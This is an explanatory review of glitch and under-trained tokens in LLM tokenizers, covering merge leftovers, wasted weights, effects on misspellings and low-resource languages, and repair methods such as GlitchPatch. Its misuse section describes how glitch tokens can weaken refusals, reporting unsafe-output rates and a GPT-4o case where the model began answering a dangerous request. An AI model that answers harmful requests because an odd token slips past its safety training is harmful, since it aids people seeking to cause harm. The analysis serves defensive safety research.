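Some tokens are rare in correct English but appear when people make typing errors. Sun, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LiteToken*, searched six tokenizers for leftovers of merging, such as " includ" and " tremend". They looked for tokens that usually ended up inside longer ones, then ruled out those that appeared next to many different tokens. This kept useful pieces like "re", which combine freely, from being counted with leftovers like " includ", which have only a few continuations. By this method, leftovers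 made up 4% to 10% of the entries written in plain Latin characters. GPT-4o's tokenizer had 10,337 leftovers.

"Assembly" is normally one token, but the tokenizer may split the typo "asssembly" into "ass" and "sembly", a leftover that the model has rarely seen. Sun and colleagues made 10,000 such changes to questions from HotpotQA, a general-knowledge benchmark, so that every question contained a leftover. They scored answers with F1, which measures how much an answer's words overlap with those of the correct answer. The errors lowered the score by 1.78 points in Qwen3-8B and by 0.98 in Qwen3-32B.

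When Sun and colleagues removed the leftovers from the tokenizer, the losses from misspelling shrank to 0.82 and 0.29 points, but this overstates the benefit. Although every misspelled question contained a leftover, the removal raised scores on those questions by half a point at most, from 79.66 to 80.16 in the smaller model and from 83.12 to 83.30 in the larger one. The published losses imply that the rest of the apparent improvement came from slightly lower scores on the correctly spelled questions.

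### How much of the model do they waste?

Every vocabulary entry takes up space in the model, whether or not anyone uses it. In gpt-oss-120b, Finke (2025), in *What GPT-oss leaks about OpenAI's training data*, counted about 936 tokens that apparently never occurred in training. Each has 2,880 numbers in the embedding table and another 2,880 in the output matrix, which makes

936 × 2,880 × 2 ≈ 5.4 million weights

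OpenAI's *gpt-oss* model card lists a vocabulary of 201,088 entries and describes the tokenizer as GPT-4o's with control tokens added for a new message format. The low-quality tokens take up about 0.005% of the model's roughly 117 billion parameters. All but about 14 of these tokens are reserved entries, so hardly any are junk text.

Finke's group doesn't include the spam phrases, but counting them, or the leftovers, also gives a small figure:

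| Entries in gpt-oss-120b | Number | Weights | Share of the model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apparently never trained | about 936 | 5.4 million | 0.0046% |
| Polluted Chinese tokens | 912 | 5.3 million | 0.0045% |
| Latin-script leftovers | 10,337 | 59.5 million | 0.05% |
| Whole vocabulary | 201,088 | 1.16 billion | 1.0% |

The last row shows that the two tables would waste at most 1% of the model, even if every entry were useless. Finke suggests that fixing the glitch tokens could make the model slightly cheaper to run.

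Useless tokens waste a larger share of a small model, because the vocabulary takes up more of it. Assuming that 10% of the vocabulary is useless, Sun and colleagues estimate that the waste in Alibaba's Qwen family would be 2.6% of a model with 0.6 billion weights but only 0.5% of one with 32 billion. Their own search found 4,784 leftover tokens in Qwen's tokenizer, or about 3% of its roughly 152,000 entries. At that rate, the smaller model would waste about 0.8% of its weights.

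The search covered only Latin-script tokens, so the full number is higher. The count also depends on how the researchers distinguished leftover tokens from useful ones, and the paper gives two different values for one of its thresholds.

### Models trained without the leftovers

The best way to measure the harm from low-quality tokens would be to train two models that differ only in their vocabularies. Lian, Xiong and colleagues (2024) came close to this in *Scaffold-BPE*. They built two vocabularies of 32,000 entries from The Pile, one with ordinary BPE and one with a rule that removes leftover tokens.

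After each merge, the rule removes either of the joined tokens from the final vocabulary if that token has become rarer than the next pair to be merged. This frees a place for another token. In the earlier corpus of "low", "lower", "newest" and "widest", the rule removes "es" because it has no uses left once it has joined "t", while the next pair, l+o, occurs seven times. Leftover tokens like this made up about 6% of the ordinary vocabulary.

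Lian and colleagues then trained models of three sizes with each vocabulary and tested them on common-sense questions. These are the average scores over seven benchmarks:

| Model size | Training tokens | Ordinary BPE | Leftovers removed | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 468 million | 100 billion | 50.8% | 52.1% | 1.3 |
| 468 million | 300 billion | 52.3% | 54.1% | 1.8 |
| 1.2 billion | 100 billion | 53.4% | 54.5% | 1.1 |
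| 6.7 billion | 100 billion | 58.8% | 60.0% | 1.2 |

Better compression doesn't explain the gain. The cleaned vocabulary averaged 3.889 bytes of text per token, compared with 3.879 for the ordinary one, an improvement of only 0.3%. When Lian and colleagues trained two 468-million-parameter models on the same amount of text, the gain was still about 1.2 points. On TriviaQA, a quiz benchmark, the largest model improved from 15.6% to 18.9%.

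A gain of more than a point is surprisingly large for this change. The replacement tokens were on average only 76% more frequent than the leftovers, so most of the leftovers can't have been close to untrained. The experiment also combines the effects of removing rare tokens and adding more useful ones.

Lian and colleagues report that all the differences are statistically significant, but each comparison seems to rest on one model per vocabulary. Retraining the same model from different random starting values can also change its scores, and measuring that variation would require training it several times. Some of the scores are also close to what guessing would achieve. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, always answering "yes" would score about 62%, and both of the smallest models scored lower than that.

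Chizhov and colleagues found smaller effects in machine translation. Their method, Picky BPE, removes a token during merging if nearly all its uses are inside the new, longer token. They trained small translation models with vocabularies of 8,192 entries, using different thresholds for removal, and scored them with BLEU, which measures how closely a translation matches a human one:

| Translation | Ordinary BPE | Picky BPE, lowest to highest |
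|---|---|---|
| English to German | 30.1 | 30.0 to 30.6 |
| German to Estonian | 19.4 | 19.8 to 19.9 |
| Ukrainian to Estonian | 16.9 | 15.8 to 17.2 |

Most of these differences are within the margin of error, which is 0.7 points or more. A second measure, COMET, showed small but statistically significant gains in all three cases for at least one threshold. Picky BPE also compressed text at least as well as ordinary BPE. Removing leftovers did no clear harm in either set of experiments, but only Lian and colleagues found a substantial benefit. No other group has tested removal at the scale of current models.

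### Faulty tokens or too many pieces?

In languages other than English, a word may be a single token that the model hardly learned, or the tokenizer may split it into many small pieces that are each common but carry little meaning. Splitting is the more frequent problem, and it adds tokens, which makes text slower and more expensive to process even when the model understands it.

Splitting Chinese characters into several tokens can also affect meaning. Most characters contain a semantic radical, a component that often hints at the meaning. The characters for "tea" (茶) and "stem" (茎), for example, both contain the radical for "grass". Unicode groups characters by radical, so characters with the same radical often begin with the same bytes and, when split, the same token.

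In *Tokenization Changes Meaning in Large Language Models*, Haslett (2025) tested whether models treat these tokens as clues. GPT-4's tokenizer splits 89% of 4,895 characters into several tokens, Llama 3's splits 64% and GPT-4o's 57%. In GPT-4o, two characters with the same first token share a radical about 94% of the time, compared with about 2% for random pairs, so the token is a good but sometimes misleading clue.

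Haslett asked the three models whether pairs of characters contain the same radical. Each character had four partners of similar frequency, such as these for GPT-4o and 骆 ("camel"), which contains the "horse" radical:

| Partner | Same radical? | Same first token? |
|---|---|---|
| 骐 ("spotted horse") | Yes | Yes |
| 驸 ("extra horse") | Yes | No |
| 骶 ("tailbone") | No | Yes |
| 隼 ("falcon") | No | No |

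A model that relies on the first token would wrongly group "camel" with "tailbone" and separate it from "extra horse". All three models made systematic errors of this kind. They made similar errors when rating how close two characters were in meaning and when picking the odd one out of five. In 12 European languages, the models also made errors when the last token of a word didn't match its grammatical ending.

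These first tokens are incomplete but not necessarily under-trained. The model learned what characters with the same first token usually have in common and applied it to an exception. More training on each token wouldn't remove such errors. Larger tokens may not help either. The models did worse on characters that had their own token than on characters split into three bytes, perhaps because a single token hides the bytes that hint at the radical. But few people ask a chatbot about radicals, and in a normal sentence the surrounding words usually make the meaning clear. Haslett's results don't show how often ordinary Chinese answers are wrong.

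Faulty tokens and excessive splitting need opposite fixes. Replacing a faulty token with smaller ones often helps, but if the tokenizer already splits a language too finely, smaller pieces make the results worse, as Ghosh and Jyothi found when they split text at random in 27 languages. Developers can reduce splitting by giving a language more vocabulary entries, but each new entry is rarer than the last and so more likely to be poorly learned.

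GPT-4o's vocabulary splits far fewer Chinese characters than GPT-4's, but it also contains 912 polluted Chinese tokens. Most people writing Chinese probably gained from the change, because they use common characters constantly and rarely type polluted phrases such as lottery slogans. They would have gained more if OpenAI had used those 912 places for ordinary words, so that normal text took fewer tokens.

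Many faulty tokens in other languages are harmless because nobody writes them. Korean combines 19 opening consonants, 21 vowels and 28 possible endings (counting no ending as one) into 11,172 syllables, many of which don't occur in any ordinary word. The unused syllables in Qwen1.5's vocabulary are therefore badly trained but almost never appear in a prompt. Sun and colleagues also found that Qwen has a token for "莫名其", the first three characters of the idiom "莫名其妙" ("confusing"), which Chinese writers never use without the fourth.

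The risk is greater for languages with little training data, where the faulty token can be an everyday word. Finke asked GPT-5 to repeat "ауааԥсыра", which means "population" in Abkhaz, a language of the Caucasus. GPT-5 replied in Malayalam, a language of southern India, with a word that apparently means "people". The model seems to have learned roughly what the Abkhaz word means but not how to write it or which language it belongs to. This is a single example, but an Abkhaz speaker is far more likely to type that word than an English speaker is to type " SolidGoldMagikarp". English-language benchmarks can't measure how often this happens.

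## Do low-quality tokens make misuse easier?

Glitch tokens probably make some models more likely to answer harmful requests, but it isn't clear by how much. In two experiments by overlapping teams, models gave far fewer unsafe answers after the researchers repaired the glitch tokens in the requests. But neither the abstract of the first study nor the preprint of the second reports how often the models answered the same requests without a glitch token.

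### Why a strange token might weaken a refusal

Late in a model's training, developers show it harmful requests and teach it to refuse them. Almost all of these requests are in ordinary language, so the model may refuse less reliably when a request looks unlike anything it was trained on. Land and Bartolo, citing earlier work, mention this as a possible danger of under-trained tokens, but they don't test it.

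*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) provides some indirect support. It found that refusal depends partly on the familiar formatting around a request, and not only on its content. It also argues that recognising harm and deciding to refuse are separate processes inside a model, so a model could recognise that a request is harmful and still answer it. But the formatting in these experiments consisted of tokens that models see constantly, so the results don't show what a barely trained token does.

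An under-trained token may also make a model produce nothing useful. Sander Land told MIT Technology Review that such a token gives a model "kind of a random signal". He said Llama 3 would reply with blank space, and another model, which he thought was Gemini, wrote an essay about El Niño. These replies aren't refusals, but they wouldn't help someone with a harmful purpose.

A glitch token makes misuse easier only if it disrupts the model's refusal and leaves the answer coherent. Suppose a model normally answers 5% of harmful requests, always coherently. If a glitch token raises that to 50% but only one in ten of those answers makes sense, the model still gives usable answers to 5% of harmful requests.

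The confusion may not spread that far, though. When Tang and colleagues asked models about other parts of a sentence that contained a glitch token, the models did equally well with and without retokenization. So a model can often understand the rest of a request, and could give a coherent harmful answer. But it should also be able to recognise that the request is harmful, so a failure to refuse would need another explanation, such as the separation between recognising harm and refusing.

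### Reports about GPT-4o

The first reports of misuse involving polluted tokens came in May 2024, days after OpenAI released GPT-4o. According to MIT Technology Review, users found that spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary could "in rare cases" produce answers that OpenAI's rules forbid. Zhengyang Geng, the Carnegie Mellon student who had asked GPT-4o to translate some of these phrases, said it was "pretty easy" to cause undefined behaviour with them. In his tests, the model started to answer a dangerous request that it would normally decline.

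Geng didn't publish the tests, so there is no record of how many attempts he made or how often the model answered the same request without the rare phrases. He also said that, although the model didn't refuse, a second safety system detected the unsafe text and blocked it when the answer was nearly complete.

GPT-4o's spam phrases are also a poor test of whether unpleasant content matters, because many of them are both polluted and poorly learned. A harmless token that was equally poorly learned might have had the same effect. A well-learned obscene word could even make refusal more likely, because the model would recognise it. For example, GPT-4 refused to repeat an offensive word in tests by Li and colleagues.

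Two public trackers recorded the pollution, but neither adds evidence of misuse. The AI Incident Database's automatic classification lists the case as an unintentional lack of capability or robustness, not as misuse. The OECD's page, *Chinese AI Language Models Polluted by Inappropriate Internet Content, Study Finds* (2025), treats one news article as describing only a hazard because it reported no direct harm. But for another article about the same research, the page states that the pollution had directly led to harm.

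### Two experiments with repaired tokens

Tang and colleagues presented the first of the two experiments in August 2026 at USENIX Security, a major computer security conference. They measured the unsafe-output rate, the share of harmful requests that a model answers instead of refusing, as scored by a judge. According to the abstract, the rate averaged 96.36% with glitch tokens and fell to 2.87% after they applied GlitchEdit, a repair that changes the tokens' embeddings.

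According to the abstract, the effect also carries over to other model families, other tokenizers and moderation systems, which are separate programs that screen text for harmful content. If so, a second layer of protection like the one Geng encountered might fail too. The abstract gives no separate figures for moderation systems.

Other tokenizers usually split the same string into several ordinary tokens, so it is surprising that the effect would carry over to them. Some vocabularies do share bad entries. Land and Bartolo found a string that is under-trained in Llama 3, Qwen1.5 and StableLM2, a model from Stability AI. But if a string still weakens refusals after a tokenizer has split it into well-trained tokens, under-training can't be the reason. The cause might instead be the wording of the request or the mere presence of an odd string.

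The second experiment is in the October 2026 preprint on GlitchPatch, the retokenization method. Five of its six authors also worked on the USENIX paper, so it isn't an independent replication. Tang and colleagues wrote 1,000 harmful requests for each of three models and put a randomly chosen glitch token in each. They then compared the unsafe-output rates with and without repair:

| Model | No repair | After GlitchEdit | After GlitchPatch |
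|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 30.9% | 12.7% | 9.2% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 22.1% | 7.6% | 4.9% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 17.3% | 6.2% | 4.1% |
| Mean | 23.4% | 8.8% | 6.1% |

In total, the models gave 703 unsafe answers before repair and 182 after GlitchPatch. With 3,000 requests, chance can't plausibly explain a drop of that size.

### Why is one starting rate four times the other?

The preprint states that its experiment follows the USENIX study and reproduces earlier findings. The effect is in the same direction, but 23.4% is only about a quarter of 96.36%. The choice of tokens is one likely reason for the difference.

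In the preprint, Tang and colleagues drew tokens evenly from all those that had failed at least one of their three tasks. These included tokens that failed only the counting task (15% to 29% of the total in these three models), many of which may be normal. The USENIX abstract describes "straightforward exploitation methods" but doesn't explain how the team chose its tokens. If they favoured tokens known to cause serious failures, they would have got a much higher rate.

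A simple calculation shows how much this could matter. Suppose a share w of the preprint's tokens had the same effect as those in the USENIX study, and requests with the other tokens led to unsafe answers at a rate b. The overall rate would be

23.4 = 96.36w + b(1 − w)

If b is zero, w is about 24%, and if b is 10%, w is about 16%. The two starting rates are therefore compatible if between about a sixth and a quarter of the preprint's tokens were highly effective, but there are no results for individual tokens to check this.

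The choice of requests could affect the unsafe-output rate just as much. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Stanfords HELM Safety Benchmark* (2025) lists six models' safety scores, where 1 is the safest, on standard sets of harmful requests that weren't built around rare tokens. DeepSeek's R1 scored 0.98 on SimpleSafetyTests but only 0.47 on HarmBench, and xAI's Grok-4 scored 0.92 and 0.40. If these scores are roughly the share of requests that a model handles safely, R1's unsafe-output rate would be 2% on SimpleSafetyTests and 53% on HarmBench. Neither the preprint nor the USENIX abstract identifies the source of its harmful requests.

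The models also differ in how readily they refuse. In the preprint, Mistral-7B's starting rate is nearly twice that of Llama-3.1-70B, although more of Mistral's glitch tokens failed only the counting task. Mistral may refuse less often regardless of which tokens a request contains.

The results for GlitchEdit are also hard to reconcile. After repair, the unsafe-output rate was 2.87% in the USENIX study but 8.8% in the preprint, even though the preprint's rate before repair was far lower. GlitchEdit repaired only 53% to 65% of the glitch tokens in the preprint's three models, so many requests still contained an unrepaired token. The USENIX study may have used tokens that were easier to repair, or requests that its models normally refused.

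### The missing baseline

The token's own contribution is the difference between two rates:

contribution = (unsafe rate with the token) − (unsafe rate for the same request without it)

The preprint gives only the first of these rates. The tokens added about 21 percentage points if the models would have answered 2% of the plain requests, but only about 3 if they would have answered 20%. The USENIX abstract doesn't give the second rate either, so readers can't tell how much the tokens contributed to its 96.36%.

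The rates after repair can partly substitute for rates on plain requests. Because GlitchPatch leaves the text of a request unchanged, the drop of 17.3 points must come from the change in tokens. This is the best evidence that glitch tokens affect refusal. But even when the tokenizer splits a strange string well, its presence might make the model more or less likely to refuse, so the unsafe-output rate for plain requests could be above or below 6.1%.

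As with the hallucination experiments, the preprint has no matching test with ordinary tokens, so part of the drop could come from the unusual splitting itself.

A comparison of four repair methods suggests that unsafe answers don't depend only on whether the model can read the token. These are averages for the same three models:

| Repair | Glitch tokens repaired | Unsafe-output rate afterwards |
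|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 23.4% |
| GlitchProber | 26% | 21.2% |
| GlitchEdit | 60% | 8.8% |
| GlitchCleaner | 73% | 15.6% |
| GlitchPatch | 87% | 6.1% |

GlitchCleaner repaired more tokens than GlitchEdit but left nearly twice as many unsafe answers. Tang and colleagues say this is because GlitchEdit targets unsafe behaviour directly. If so, GlitchEdit may make tokens readable and also give them embeddings that encourage refusal. The fall to 2.87% in the USENIX study would then overstate how much of the original problem came from misread tokens.

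### What the judge counted as unsafe

GPT-5.6-Terra judged the answers in the preprint. On 100 randomly chosen outputs, it agreed with two human annotators 93% of the time. That agreement is high enough to detect a fall from 23.4% to 6.1%, but the 7% disagreement rate is larger than the final rate. The difference between GlitchPatch (6.1%) and GlitchEdit (8.8%) is therefore less certain than the overall drop.

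The judge decided only whether an output was unsafe, not whether it was correct, complete or useful to someone trying to cause harm. The preprint also limited every output to 64 tokens, or about 50 words of English. That is enough for a model to agree to a request and begin an answer, but usually too short for detailed instructions. The limit could bias the rate of unsafe outputs in either direction, because some answers counted as unsafe might have become nonsense a few sentences later, while some that looked harmless might have become dangerous after the cut-off.

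If a model stops refusing but gives only vague or wrong answers, its safety training has failed, but the risk is less serious because the answers give little practical help. The documentation for garak, the open-source scanner, describes the effect of glitch tokens as less stable performance and doesn't mention unsafe answers.

Tang and colleagues notified nine providers, but the USENIX abstract mentions no replies. It names two of them, OpenAI and Anthropic, and neither appears to have responded publicly. Companies can fix such problems without announcing it, as OpenAI apparently did with ChatGPT in 2023.

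### Identifying the model behind a service

Rare tokens can also be used harmlessly, to help identify which model a chatbot runs on when the company selling access does not disclose it. The tokens the model fails on give a clue to its vocabulary, as with the Mistral model that failed on strings typical of Llama 2.

Users can tell some models apart by their wrong answers to a glitch token, even when the models share a vocabulary. In early February 2023, one user reported that when asked to repeat the best-known glitch token, ChatGPT and text-davinci-003 reliably wrote "distribute", while the older text-davinci-002 reliably wrote "disperse". Code-davinci-002, a related model without the same instruction tuning, often produced both words. A customer could use differences like these to check whether a reseller is supplying the model it advertises.

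Several tokens together give much stronger evidence than one. Suppose model A fails to repeat 80% of the tokens on a list and model B fails on 20%. If an unknown service fails on 15 of 20 tokens, each failure makes A four times as likely relative to B, and each success makes it four times less likely. The combined ratio is

4¹⁵ / 4⁵ = 4¹⁰ ≈ 1,000,000

in favour of A. This assumes that the failures are independent, but related tokens often fail together, so the real evidence would be weaker. A provider can also change the pattern by updating the model, filtering known strings or repairing the tokens. A mismatch therefore doesn't prove that the service is running a different model.

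## How can low-quality tokens be prevented or repaired?

Developers can prevent many low-quality tokens by building the tokenizer from the same filtered data that will train the model, and by checking the vocabulary before training starts. After training, the most effective repair in published tests replaces each known glitch token in a prompt with other tokens that spell the same text. Its inventors report that it fixes 85% of glitch tokens, but no independent group appears to have tested it. The replacement also has no effect on junk tokens in the model's own output.

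### Building a cleaner vocabulary

Land and Bartolo recommend building the tokenizer from text that represents the model's training data. GPT-NeoX 20B's developers did this by training both the tokenizer and the model on The Pile. This can be difficult because developers must finalize the vocabulary before training starts but often keep filtering the data for months afterwards.

The text also needs the same preprocessing at every stage, including when users type prompts, and running the same cleaning code each time takes almost no extra work. GPT-2 has tokens for the tab and the carriage return (a character that Windows programs put at the end of a line), but its weights suggest that it never trained on them. In Mistral's models, most of the under-trained tokens that Land and Bartolo found were runs of punctuation ending in a carriage return. Yi, a model from the Chinese company 01.AI, has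 tokens such as "nConsequently", probably because a program mishandled the line-break code "\n" and left the "n" behind.

Land and Bartolo suggest limiting how much one document can add to a pair's count, to stop a single repetitive file from creating tokens. With a limit of 10, a file that repeats a dummy phrase 5,000 times would count as 10 occurrences, while a word that appears twice in each of a million documents would keep its full count. They didn't test the idea. The limit would probably have kept the dummy Latin out of StarCoder2's vocabulary, but it would have done little to keep out GPT-4o's lottery phrases, because spammers plant those on many different pages. Removing that kind of spam requires filtering the tokenizer's data.

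Matching the data doesn't remove fragments left over from merging either. The few bad tokens in GPT-NeoX include "FFIRMED" and " affidav", which are pieces of "AFFIRMED" and "affidavit". Developers can use a version of BPE that drops such fragments as it builds the vocabulary, and Lian, Chizhov and their colleagues found no clear harm from this in their experiments. The Unigram algorithm leaves no such fragments because it doesn't build tokens by merging. Land and Bartolo note that few developers use it, although some research suggests that it works better than BPE.

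A developer can also keep the fragments and make sure the model learns them. BPE-dropout skips some merges at random during training, so the model is sometimes trained on "affidavit" in pieces, including " affidav". This splits the text into more tokens, which makes training more expensive. Land and Bartolo knew of no direct comparison on leading models. Models that read raw bytes avoid the problem, but they are slower unless developers also change the models' design.

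### Checking the vocabulary before and after training

Some checks need only the tokenizer. An ordinary computer can quickly search a whole vocabulary for unreachable tokens. Sorting the entries by length is even easier, and would have shown OpenAI the lottery phrases before it trained GPT-4o. Shorter phrases that look innocent, like "green grass", are harder to catch.

Developers can also omit the thirteen byte values that valid UTF-8 never uses, keeping the other 243. StarCoder2's developers also removed F1, which valid UTF-8 can use, so their tokenizer replaces that byte with the end-of-document marker. The mistake probably does little harm, because F1 begins only characters that Unicode hasn't assigned yet, but it shows why developers should test a vocabulary after removing anything from it.

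Developers can next count how often each token occurs in the training data, which adds little work because they have to tokenize that data anyway. Land and Bartolo also recommend training a small model first and looking for under-trained tokens in it. For a vocabulary of 256,000 entries, their method tests about 5,100 candidates with three prompts each, so the model generates roughly 15,000 very short answers. A bad entry is easy to replace at this stage, but a replacement added after the main training run would start with an untrained embedding and so have the same problem.

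Several developers have corrected mistakes that outsiders found. Google released a fix for Gemma after Land and Bartolo reported that its tokenizer split HTML tags that had their own tokens. 01.AI advised users to avoid one version of Yi's tokenizer, which had a similar problem. Land and Bartolo also traced some odd tokens in Cohere's vocabulary to an open-source program that turned images of the English flag into emoji followed by invisible characters. That program now includes their correction. These were all errors in software or settings, which a developer can correct without retraining. The spam phrases in GPT-4o's vocabulary are harder to remove, and OpenAI kept the same vocabulary for GPT-5.

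A scanner such as garak can test a finished model for low-quality tokens, but many of the strings it tests come from GPT-2's vocabulary. Newer tokenizers usually split these strings, including " TheNitromeFan", into ordinary pieces, so a developer whose model uses a different vocabulary needs a list made for that model.

### Why more training can make the model worse

An obvious repair is to train the finished model on the tokens it missed. Zhang and colleagues tried this with Llama-2-7b-chat, using 3,000 prompts to repeat a token, each paired with the correct answer. The model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, fell from 45.3% to 22.9%, below the 25% expected from guessing. The share of programming problems it solved on the first attempt fell from 12.9% to 0.9%.

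When Fan and colleagues fine-tuned the same model on its glitch tokens, its MMLU score fell only from 46.4% to 42.3%, so the damage seems to depend heavily on how the model is trained. Training on thousands of nearly identical questions probably makes a model better at repeating strings but worse at everything else, and mixing in ordinary text might protect its other abilities. Researchers have instead looked for repairs that leave most or all of the model's weights unchanged.

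### Correcting activations, embeddings or weights

Zhang and colleagues' repair, GlitchProber, corrects the model's internal activity while the model reads the prompt. It runs a random tenth of the normal tokens through the model and records their MLP activity. It then finds the neurons with values above 1 for more than 99% of those tokens, and the neurons with values of 1 or less for all of them.

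When the prompt contains a known glitch token, GlitchProber adjusts the value a of each neuron in these groups:

a ← a + β, for neurons that should be active

a ← a / α, for neurons that should be quiet

It calculates β from the average shortfall in glitch tokens' activations in the first group of neurons and α from the average excess in the second, using constants chosen for each model. If β is 1.5 and α is 4, adding β raises a neuron that should be active from 0.4 to 1.9, and dividing by α lowers one that should be quiet from 6 to 1.5. The model then continues from the corrected values.

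In Llama 2, Zhang and colleagues corrected layers 19 to 28, because they found that changing layers very close to the output made the repair less effective. Their calculated values of α and β repaired 50% of glitch tokens on average, compared with 37% when they used β = 1.5 and α = 4 for every model. Much of the benefit therefore comes from adjusting the right neurons in the right direction, even if the size of the adjustment is imprecise.

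GlitchEdit, which Tang and colleagues presented in their USENIX Security paper, changes the token's embedding once and leaves the rest of the model alone. It mixes the embedding with those of nearby normal tokens. If e is the old embedding and n is the average of the neighbours, a simple mixture is

e′ = (1 − α)e + αn

If e = (0.2, −0.4), n = (1.0, 0.6) and α = 0.7, the new embedding is (0.76, 0.30). In their comparison of repairs, Tang and colleagues tried one to ten neighbours and values of α from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. They kept a mixture only if the model then handled the token correctly.

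Mixing a token's embedding with those of its neighbours makes sense if the token already lies near words with related meanings, but it could also make the token harder to tell apart from them. If a model confuses the German "wurden" with "werden", moving one embedding towards the other might preserve the rough meaning but wouldn't help with the spelling. For a completely untrained token, the neighbours are little better than a random choice. If the model uses the same embedding table for input and output, the edit also changes how likely the model is to produce the token.

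Fan and colleagues' GlitchCleaner trains a small set of extra weights that work only when the prompt contains a listed glitch token. It uses LoRA, a standard way of adjusting a large matrix W by adding the product of two thin ones, A and B:

W′ = W + λ(s/r)AB

Here r is the width of the thin matrices, s is a scaling factor, and λ is a switch that is 1 if the prompt contains a listed token and 0 otherwise. Fan and colleagues set both r and s to 4. They add the new weights to two MLP matrices in each chosen layer and train them on questions about the glitch tokens, keeping the original weights fixed.

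The thin pairs add about 1.2 million weights to Llama-2-7b, less than 0.02% of the model. Each of these MLP matrices has 4,096 × 11,008 entries, or about 45 million, while its thin pair has 4 × (4,096 + 11,008), or about 60,000. Two matrices in each of ten layers get a pair.

Fan and colleagues describe the method as lossless because prompts without listed tokens run on the unchanged original model. But the switch applies to the whole prompt, so one glitch token in a long contract turns on the extra weights for the entire contract and the answer.

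### Why deleting a merge rule backfires

These three methods all need access to the model's internals. Many companies run a fixed version of a model that they have already tested and would have to retest after changing its weights or calculations. Repairing the tokenizer leaves the model unchanged. The simplest such repair deletes the merge rule that creates the glitch token, so the tokenizer stops one step earlier and gives the model two smaller tokens.

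Deleting a token's merge rule can also break other tokens that depend on it. In Qwen3.8-27B, for example, deleting the rule for the glitch token "rastructure" also breaks the normal token "Infrastructure".

Tang and colleagues measured the overall effect by deleting the last merge behind every glitch token. In Llama-3.1-8B, this fixed 36.82% of the glitch tokens and broke 9.73% of the normal ones. Because the vocabulary has nearly five times as many normal tokens as glitch tokens, deletion broke more tokens than it fixed, and the share of glitch tokens rose from 17.2% to 18.9%. Deletion would have lowered that share only if it had broken fewer than 7.6% of the normal tokens (8,110 repairs / 106,230 normal tokens). In Qwen3.8-27B, it fixed 40.73% of the glitch tokens and broke 6.48% of the normal ones, and the share of glitch tokens rose from 11.9% to 12.7%.

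Deleting earlier merges as well didn't solve the problem. In Llama, deleting one level of merges fixed 37% of glitch tokens, deleting two fixed 33%, and deleting three fixed 38%. In Qwen, deleting two levels fixed the most, at 44%. In both models, the number of broken tokens grew with each level deleted.

### How GlitchPatch chooses a replacement

GlitchPatch runs after the tokenizer has finished. "Infrastructure" is a single token by then, so GlitchPatch doesn't change it. If "rastructure" remains as a separate token, GlitchPatch uses a lookup table to replace it with a sequence of normal tokens that encodes exactly the same bytes. The model then processes the new sequence as usual.

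Most of the work goes into making the table. For each glitch token, GlitchPatch looks for ways to spell its text with normal tokens from anywhere in the vocabulary, not only the pieces BPE merged to build it. When Tang and colleagues allowed only those pieces, the share of glitch tokens fixed in Qwen3.8-27B fell from 87.5% to 73.8%.

Many tokens have dozens of possible spellings, and testing them all would take too long. GlitchPatch therefore gives each candidate p a quick score:

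J(p) = (sum of the pieces' failure rates) + 0.5 × (sum of the failure rates of neighbouring pairs) + 0.02 × (number of added tokens)

GlitchPatch estimates the failure rates with three short prompts and reuses the estimates whenever the same piece or pair comes up again. The pairs matter because two well-learned tokens can still be unfamiliar together, as Jang and colleagues found with incomplete tokens. GlitchPatch keeps the eight lowest-scoring candidates, each of which may add at most eight tokens.

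Each of these candidates must then allow the model to repeat the string, spell it and count its characters. Those that pass go through twelve further prompts, which include finding the string in a sentence, spelling it backwards and comparing its length with another string's. GlitchPatch compares the results with those for the original token and calculates a utility:

U = N_fix / m − κ(N_reg / m₊) − λ(Δ / B)

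N_fix is the number of prompts the model failed before and now passes, and N_reg is the number it passed before and now fails. The model passed m₊ of the m = 12 prompts with the original token. Δ is the number of added tokens, and B is the limit of eight. Tang and colleagues set κ to 2 and λ to 0.02 (this λ is unrelated to GlitchCleaner's switch).

Suppose a model passes four of the twelve prompts with "rastructure", and two candidates remain. The pieces and results here are invented:

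| Candidate | Added tokens | Failures fixed | Passes broken | Prompts passed | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ra + structure | 1 | 6 | 0 | 10 of 12 | 0.498 |
| ra + struct + ure | 2 | 7 | 1 | 10 of 12 | 0.078 |

For "ra + structure", the utility is 6/12 − 0 − 0.02 × 1/8 = 0.4975. For "ra + struct + ure", it is 7/12 − 2 × 1/4 − 0.02 × 2/8 ≈ 0.078. Both let the model pass ten prompts, but GlitchPatch chooses "ra + structure" because it doesn't break any prompts that worked before. The model must then pass four new prompts with that spelling. If it fails any of them, GlitchPatch keeps the original token and doesn't try the other spelling, which reduces the chance of accepting one that succeeded by luck.

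A candidate also needs a utility above 0.05. This rule and the penalty make GlitchPatch conservative. If the model passed only one of the twelve prompts with the original token, a candidate that fails that prompt has a utility of at most 11/12 − 2, which is negative, so GlitchPatch rejects it even if the model now passes the other eleven. In practice the penalty makes little difference, since changing κ to 1 or 4 moved Qwen's fix rate by less than a point.

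### How the repairs compare

Tang and colleagues tested all four methods on the full vocabularies of ten models. A token counted as fixed if the model could now repeat it, spell it and count its characters:

| Repair | Mean fix rate | Lowest to highest model | Normal tokens broken, all models | Mean preparation time | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GlitchProber | 24.63% | 12% to 36% | 382 | 2.2 hours | about 9.2% |
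| GlitchEdit | 58.39% | 51% to 66% | 182 | 4.3 hours | none |
| GlitchCleaner | 70.73% | 59% to 81% | 713 | 10.4 hours | about 1% |
| GlitchPatch | 85.10% | 81% to 91% | 0 | 0.9 hours | under 0.1% |

The preparation times are for eight A100s, a type of graphics chip for data centres. They probably don't include finding the glitch tokens, because Tang and colleagues gave every method the same finished list. GlitchPatch's delay is calculated on the assumption that one request in ten contains a token from its table. A request that contains one takes 0.3% to 0.7% longer.

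GlitchPatch broke no normal tokens because it never changes them. The other methods broke very few of the roughly 1.6 million normal tokens in the ten vocabularies. It is puzzling that GlitchCleaner broke 713, though, because according to Fan and colleagues, its extra weights stay off unless the prompt contains a listed token. A prompt about a normal token should therefore get the original model's answer. Tang and colleagues suggest that the extra weights may still have small effects on other tokens, which doesn't fit that description. The version of GlitchCleaner that Tang and colleagues tested may work differently from the original.

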